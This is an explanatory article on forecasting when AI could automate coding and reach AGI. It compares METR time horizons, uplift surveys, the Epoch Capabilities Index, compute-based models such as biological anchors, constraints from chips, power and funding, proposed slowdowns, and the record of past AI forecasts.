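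The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of the rapid growth since then, because the models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 are all above the easy stretch, and their horizons doubled about every three months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months.

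#### Clean tasks and newcomers

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack. The people it times are also new to the material, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

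Still, a constant discount for this has a limited effect on a forecast. If insiders needed a third of the time, a 16-hour horizon would count as about 5 hours. The difference is 1.6 doublings, or six months at the fast rate. Even a tenfold discount would delay the forecast date by only 13 months.

The extrapolated date would be even less reliable if ability at real work grew more slowly than the measured trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with the performance of OpenAI's and Google's models on the companies' own research tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed 33-fold gap would delay a date by about 20 months at the fast rate, but Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, adding a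 fixed delay won't correct the date.

Naam's METR-style figures are estimates derived from other benchmarks. The comparison also depends on how many tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to the AI, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The OpenAI data cover only four months, which is a better reason for doubt than the size of the gap.

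#### Tasks that never succeed

An AI with a 50% success rate may still fail the same task every time it tries. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only with the mixed third. A company that wanted to replace its engineers would need to know what the failures have in common, which it can't learn from the time horizon.

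#### The missing target

Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A very long task is also hard to define. METR wants work in which each step depends on the steps before, such as debugging a complex system. It does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Many year-long software projects are somewhere in between.

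*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may be able to tell whether next year's AI speeds up work tenfold, but not whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the evaluations in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

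### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* gave weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for this is that an AI that outperforms people on projects of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Another argument is that an AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one.

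A small bend in the trend can change the date a lot. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 9.3 doublings short of a working year. With a constant doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach a working year in 37 months, by about June 2029. If, for illustration, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would get there in 25 months, in June 2028. Under the same assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the times for infinitely many doublings add up to 40 months. Choosing this curve means accepting that AI will handle tasks of any length by a fixed date, so the evidence for the bend matters a great deal.

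Critics say there was little such evidence. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. After GPT-5 came out, a commenter called tdo posted about its 25-minute horizon at 80% success. Another commenter replied that the result was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which showed four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year.

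None did, but progress was only months behind the predicted curve. Mythos Preview's horizon in spring 2026 was more than seven times GPT-5's original measurement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At those speeds the four-hour horizon would have arrived in April or May 2026, close to when METR measured Mythos Preview at just over three hours. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by more than half, so the match is partly an effect of the new test.

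The authors now describe steady exponential growth as a reasonable default. Their more detailed model produces nearly exponential growth for a while, then faster growth as AI approaches the automated coder. So they accept part of the criticism, since the data so far can't confirm an acceleration that hasn't happened yet. They also acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how large the acceleration will be, and that the size assumed can lead to vastly different predictions.

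Doubling times have been shrinking. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whose forecast moved later after GPT-5, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a one-time boost. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* favors a one-time boost, because companies were rapidly increasing the computing they used for training with checkable rewards. The boost would end once this caught up with the computing used for the rest of training, and its lasting effect would be to bring the old trend forward by less than a year. The rapid gains of early 2026 count somewhat against that view, but only a further fall in the doubling time would be good evidence of continuing acceleration.

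### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. In their simplest model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. That part doubles when uplift goes from 1.5x to 2x, and doubles again when it goes from 2x to 3x.

Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's median inputs as an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, so it must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

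Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| An automated coder needs 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |

Among the alternative values, an uplift of 1.2x is the top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downward, and 4x is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x for the automated coder, but the authors expect the true figure to be somewhat lower.

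The target affects the date least of the inputs here. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, whereas the two values for today's uplift give dates 20 months apart. The doubling time needs the most scrutiny because the wait is proportional to it.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is a compromise. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought growth was slower.

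People who work at an AI company may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, for the same reason that a constant error in human times doesn't change METR's slope. To create a false trend, they would have to exaggerate more and more, which is possible during a year of great excitement about coding agents, and the survey can't rule it out. A skeptic who accepts only the trend might combine today's 1.2x uplift with the 3.5-month doubling time, which gives July 2028, almost the same date as Kokotajlo's inputs give.

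One advantage of time horizons is that METR can run the same tasks on every new model, whereas an uplift figure requires an estimate of how long people would have taken without AI.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is by finding the values that best fit all the results. It can then place old and new models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

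The index's points have no meaning in human terms, so the leading score of 161 in August 2026 doesn't show whether AI could do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

The index is more useful for measuring speed. Lifland and colleagues treat it as rising by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. In early 2024 the leading score began to rise about twice as fast as before, and Lifland and colleagues put the rate in August 2026 at 15 points a year. METR's doubling times shortened over roughly the same period. The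 index covers a wider range of tests than METR's software tasks, so it is decent evidence that METR's choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the acceleration in its data. But both rely heavily on questions with checkable answers, which companies can train models on directly.

Progress may then have accelerated a second time. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a similar internal index before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterward. METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast comes from these figures. The comparison period began in March 2024, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the earlier rate was already fast.

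dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic reading of the same points, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once when the larger Mythos models arrived and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR considered and rejected a jump alone, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration also fits the chart quite well. This matters for extrapolation because a forecaster can project a faster rate but can't assume another jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two readings.

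### Revenue, and why three methods agreed

The revenue method also uses the index. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on it. They extend that relationship into the future and guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an automated coder. One way to think about that revenue, from a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, is that AI for coding might soon earn more than all software engineers combined.

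At 15 points a year, the relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold annually, as Anthropic's had for several years. The authors expect growth to slow and assume that revenue will multiply by five to seven each year, so a tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12. They also note that revenue could be misleading, because a company can earn more by raising its profit margins or devoting more of its computing to customers, with no change in what its AI can do.

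With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is some reassurance because the measures come from different sources. For example, a badly wrong guess about the necessary horizon would probably have made that method's date differ from the others.

But the three methods share much of the calculation. In the full model, each method determines only how capable an automated coder must be. The same simulation of computing, research staff and AI's own contribution then determines when AI becomes that capable. If the simulated progress is too slow or too fast, all three dates are wrong in the same direction.

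By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the simulation had predicted progress that was too slow. They went back to its many runs, each with different assumptions, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the median remaining run, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a factor of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because those runs tend to have a lower rate of growth. A simpler projection, which extends the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good research directions, gave July or September 2027.

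Filtering the runs is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound and only its inputs were wrong. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the new speed for the wrong reasons. The authors had not yet worked out which was the case, so the February date deserves less trust than the later ones.

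## How do forecasts from computing power work, and what could slow progress?

A forecaster can also start from the calculation that goes into an AI system instead of from what the system can do. This method estimates how much compute it would take to train AGI, then works out when a company could afford that much. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

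Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters project effective compute instead of the raw amount. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy writes it as a product:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

All three terms refer to the largest training run at the time. If algorithms became ten times better between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 would count as ten FLOP in 2020.

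### An example with round numbers

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run at the end of 2026. Spending on that run doubles every year, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and chip prices stay the same. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year:

years to wait = log(1,000) ÷ log(6) ≈ 3.9

A company could afford to train AGI around November 2030. Changing one assumption at a time gives other dates.

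| Assumption changed | Growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6x a year | November 2030 |
| AGI needs 10 times as much | 6x a year | April 2028 |
| AGI needs 1,000,000 times as much | 6x a year | September 2034 |
| Algorithms improve 1.3x a year | 2.6x a year | March 2034 |
| Spending stops growing | 3x a year | April 2033 |

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of amounts. A forecaster who gives the tenfold gap a 25% chance, the thousandfold gap 50% and the millionfold gap 25% would put the chance of AGI at 25% by April 2028, 75% by November 2030 and 100% by September 2034. Davidson's model does this with many random draws and also varies the assumptions about growth.

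The method is attractive because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required. The lowest and highest gaps in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, but their dates are only about six and a half years apart.

### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known early forecast of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined in an interview with AXRP (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. No AI in 2020 was close enough to that level to extrapolate from, so Cotra looked at the biological processes that had produced human intelligence and used each to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need.

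- The three neural network anchors assume a model that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain. The three differ in how long the model must wait for feedback while it learns.
- The genome anchor assumes a similar running speed, but far fewer adjustable numbers in the model, roughly as many as there are bytes in the human genome.
- The lifetime anchor counts the calculation a brain does as a child grows up.
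- The evolution anchor counts the calculation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

For the neural network anchors, the training requirement is a product of three things:

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the effective horizon, or how much thinking the model does before it gets feedback on its performance. It may be seconds for a reply to a customer and years for a research program. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computing requirement by about 32 million, the number of seconds in a year. The median requirement ran from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

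Cotra then divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and, as Epoch AI describes it, left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She combined this with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms to get a median in the early 2050s.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, mainly because the first transformative system might not need to do every kind of science. AI that could automate most AI research would soon lead to AI that could do everything else. Coding and machine-learning work also seemed learnable from short tasks, which reduced the horizon.

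### What Davidson and GATE added

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of requirements but got a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the original 2053. Davidson's model allowed companies to spend more on a training run and to make up for weaker AI systems by running them on enormous amounts of compute. It also allowed AI to speed up the research that improves AI.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also introduced a gap between two levels of AI ability. At the lower level, AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. At the upper level, it could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the upper level requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. In a simple version of the forecast that leaves out any help from AI, effective compute first grows about fivefold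 a year, then slows to about 2.5-fold once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At the average growth rate, crossing the gap takes about eight years.

Cotra's forecast assumes how spending will grow, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it by simulating the whole economy. Each year in the simulation, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. If AI automates more work, output rises, which pays for more chips and makes them a better investment.

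Users of *GATE* still have to supply the amount of compute that would automate everything, and the gap below it at which automation starts to spread. Between those points, the share of tasks AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 10,000-fold, automation starts to spread at 10³² and is halfway through the remaining tasks at 10³⁴. *GATE* can therefore show what an assumption implies, but it offers no independent evidence for a date. Its standard form also assumes a planner who foresees the future perfectly, so doubt about the future never reduces investment.

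### Which number matters most

Critics distrust the requirement more than any other parameter, because nobody can measure it until someone has built AGI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended the method as a way to set limits on plausible dates. That use is fair because the date depends only weakly on the requirement.

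Underestimating algorithmic progress threw off Cotra's forecast more than the choice of anchor did. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But Cotra expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Combined with smaller underestimates, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 12 years at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one.

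Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of six image-recognition programs. The compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, but Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, so "three times as efficient" holds for only some abilities. *GATE* has the same weakness because it also reduces algorithmic progress to one number.

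Cotra also entered the growth rates as single values instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that this makes the forecast too confident. The forecast put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those most forecasters now favor.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got AGI around 2030. The new rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgment that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the assumed computing requirement several thousandfold. Astral Codex Ten takes the result as a sign that the method works once its inputs are right, but the early date still depended on a requirement nobody had measured. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups challenge the assumptions of such models as thoroughly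 as others do in climate modeling.

### Chips and power

Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips by converting each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia model from 2022. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026), the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the total at 20.2 million at the end of March.

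Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever, and this limit causes the slowdown in Davidson's simple version.

Training runs still have some room to grow. The largest in Epoch AI's figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% of that speed, the world's chips in March could have repeated the run in about 17 hours. A 100-day run on all of them would have been about 140 times as large as Grok 4's, or roughly three years of growth at the fivefold annual rate. The practical limit is lower because companies need most of those chips to serve customers and run experiments,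 but it rises as new chips are added.

Chip production is slow to expand. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows only 20% a year. Better designs partly compensate by increasing the computing power of each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the manufacturer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, while the total computing power shipped doubled.

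Demand for compute has grown even faster. Over the past decade, the price of a given amount of compute fell about 30% a year, so a fixed budget bought about 1.4 times as much each year. But from December 2025 to July 2026, the cost of renting an H100 rose 50%, so FLOP per dollar, which forecasters had expected to rise steadily, fell for anyone renting those chips.

Power has kept up so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips are doing more computing per watt. But if power keeps doubling every 10 months, a 1.1-gigawatt site, about the size of Anthropic and Amazon's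 in New Carlisle, would grow to 10 gigawatts in under three years. That one site would then use as much power as all the world's AI chips did at the start of 2026.

### Data

Larger models need more training examples. Cotra's formula has a term for training data, but Davidson's model and *GATE* leave it out. Wiblin notes that AI improves fastest where it gets frequent, automatic feedback. Companies can produce new coding problems in bulk and train models on them, rewarding solutions that pass a check. They can't do that for business strategy, where results may take months to appear and depend on much besides the strategy.

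A shortage of good data would therefore probably delay AGI more than it would delay an automated coder, because AGI has to do jobs where feedback is scarce. A forecast based on total compute can't show this difference, because it counts a FLOP spent on programming practice the same as any other.

### Money

A few companies provide most of the computing, so the forecasts depend heavily on their budgets. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at around $600 billion. To earn a good return, the data centers would have to bring in about that much revenue every year, because chips have a limited lifespan.

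In the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt that they would. The PHLX semiconductor share index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their spending, including on buildings and equipment, exceeded what their businesses brought in.

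Cash flow is the more worrying sign for a forecast. A company can ignore its share price for a long time if its profits cover its data centers. Once it spends more than it earns, it has to use up savings or raise money, which costs more when investors are nervous. The $3 trillion in commitments, some of them leases of up to 30 years, will keep some of the spending going but leave the companies less room to adjust if the revenue doesn't come.

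Wiblin reports that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year, a third of the $600 billion that the year's investment would require. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it was not growing by selling at a loss. At recent growth rates, revenue would triple to $600 billion in less than a year, but by then the companies will have bought more data centers and will need more revenue.

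In the worked example, AGI arrives about nine months later if spending grows by half each year instead of doubling, and about two years and five months later if spending stops growing. Both delays are probably underestimates, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so lower spending would also slow progress on algorithms. Even so, a funding crisis in this example delays AGI by years rather than decades, as long as algorithms keep improving.

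### Slowing down on purpose

Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, like those of Lifland and colleagues, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. During 2026, people inside AI companies began to ask for a slower pace. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,350 people have signed, by Wiblin's count. The signatories want countries to cooperate on technical and policy tools for controlling how fast AI advances. These tools would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one.

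Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes a general pause, made a more concrete proposal in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. It has some merit for compulsory assessments and testing, which a small company would find harder to afford, but less for the waiting period, which would most hurt whichever company had just pulled ahead. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has called for an industry-wide pause, which implies that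 waits of two or three months are too short.

Another objection is that foreign competitors would keep going. Their ability to compete depends partly on chips, and in November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but the gap suggests that American companies could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Governments could also enforce a limit on chips more easily than one on ideas, since chip factories are few and cost billions. But algorithms could keep improving under a limit on chips alone, and in the worked example they contribute more than spending does.

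The waits would delay the date by an amount that depends on their number, their length, and how much work continues during them. If development stops completely, the delay equals the total length of the waits, but it is half that if work continues at half speed with the older model.

| Much stronger models before the milestone | 60-day waits, work stops | 90-day waits, work stops | 90-day waits, work at half speed |
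|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 16 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder was November 2027. Two full waits would move it to between March and May 2028, a small change compared with the two years between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's.

The same rule would cause a proportionally larger delay if progress sped up. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, a full 90-day wait stretches each cycle to nine months, 1.5 times as long. If AI helps the company produce one every two months, the wait stretches each cycle to five months, 2.5 times as long.

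## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1960s, and it has not arrived by any of the dates that have passed. Herbert Simon (1965), in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, expected machines to be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky (1967), in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, thought that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines.

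Simon's deadline was 1985, and Minsky's fell in the 1990s if a generation is about 30 years. Both men knew the field as well as anyone. Simon had helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. Work that people find easier took decades longer to automate, though it was natural to suppose that it would soon follow.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and tested the old joke that AGI is always about 20 years away. More than a third of the predictions gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead, the most common range, and experts favored it as much as non-experts did. The joke is therefore an exaggeration, but it has a basis. Such a date is near enough to interest people and far enough off that nobody will check it soon. More worryingly, the experts' predictions looked much like both the non-experts'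 predictions and those that had already failed.

Later surveys asked for probabilities, which are harder to refute. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll first published in 2014. The median respondent gave machines that can do most jobs an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, so the forecast can't be scored yet.

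The expired dates are one-sided evidence, though. Until AGI exists, every predicted arrival date that passes will be wrong, and later dates can't yet be checked. The early record shows that well-informed people can be wrong by decades, but not that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon.

### The recent record

Forecasters now also predict outcomes that will be known within a year or two, such as test scores and company revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the LEAP panel, with what happened. Todd found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. The table combines several of those results with forecasts from other groups.

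| What | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, 2026 |
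| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | 421 forecasters, around the start of 2025 | $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters, 2025 | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major unsolved math problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
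| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed, but perhaps true by March 2026 if measured in lines |
| AI smarter than any one human | Elon Musk, April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the LiveCodeBench Pro score that the median expert expected in 2030. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different ones. Even so, Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size.

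Revenue forecasts were too low even among people who expected rapid progress. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Only one of Todd's forecasts, $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, may turn out too high, and only slightly.

#### Mathematics

The survey of AI researchers was off by the most. In December 2024, the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years after the survey.

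An event can come well before a forecaster's median without making the forecast bad, since the forecaster presumably gave earlier dates some chance. But other forecasters also gave low odds. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, on a question that counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. That question is stricter because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so an announcement alone doesn't settle it.

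Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Many people shared that assumption, which was reasonable because a company can train a model on problems with known answers. The result counts for more because skeptics had chosen it in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even conservative computer scientists would have said that solving a Millennium Problem was a sign that it was time to panic.

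#### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a longer test, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
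|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models caused all four results, so they are better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of that progress than of four separate mistakes. The product of the four probabilities is about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', but that would be the chance of all four results only if they were independent.

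The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend.

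#### A group that got the benchmarks right

Most of the 421 forecasters in the table expected AGI soon, according to Epoch AI's report. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025 were fairly accurate.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
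| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, so a score of 40% was a smaller increase to predict for anyone who answered late. Still, forecasters erred in both directions, and underestimating benchmark scores is more common among people who don't follow AI closely.

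This group nevertheless underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, an outdated figure that many forecasters doubled or tripled. Tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year, to $30.4 billion.

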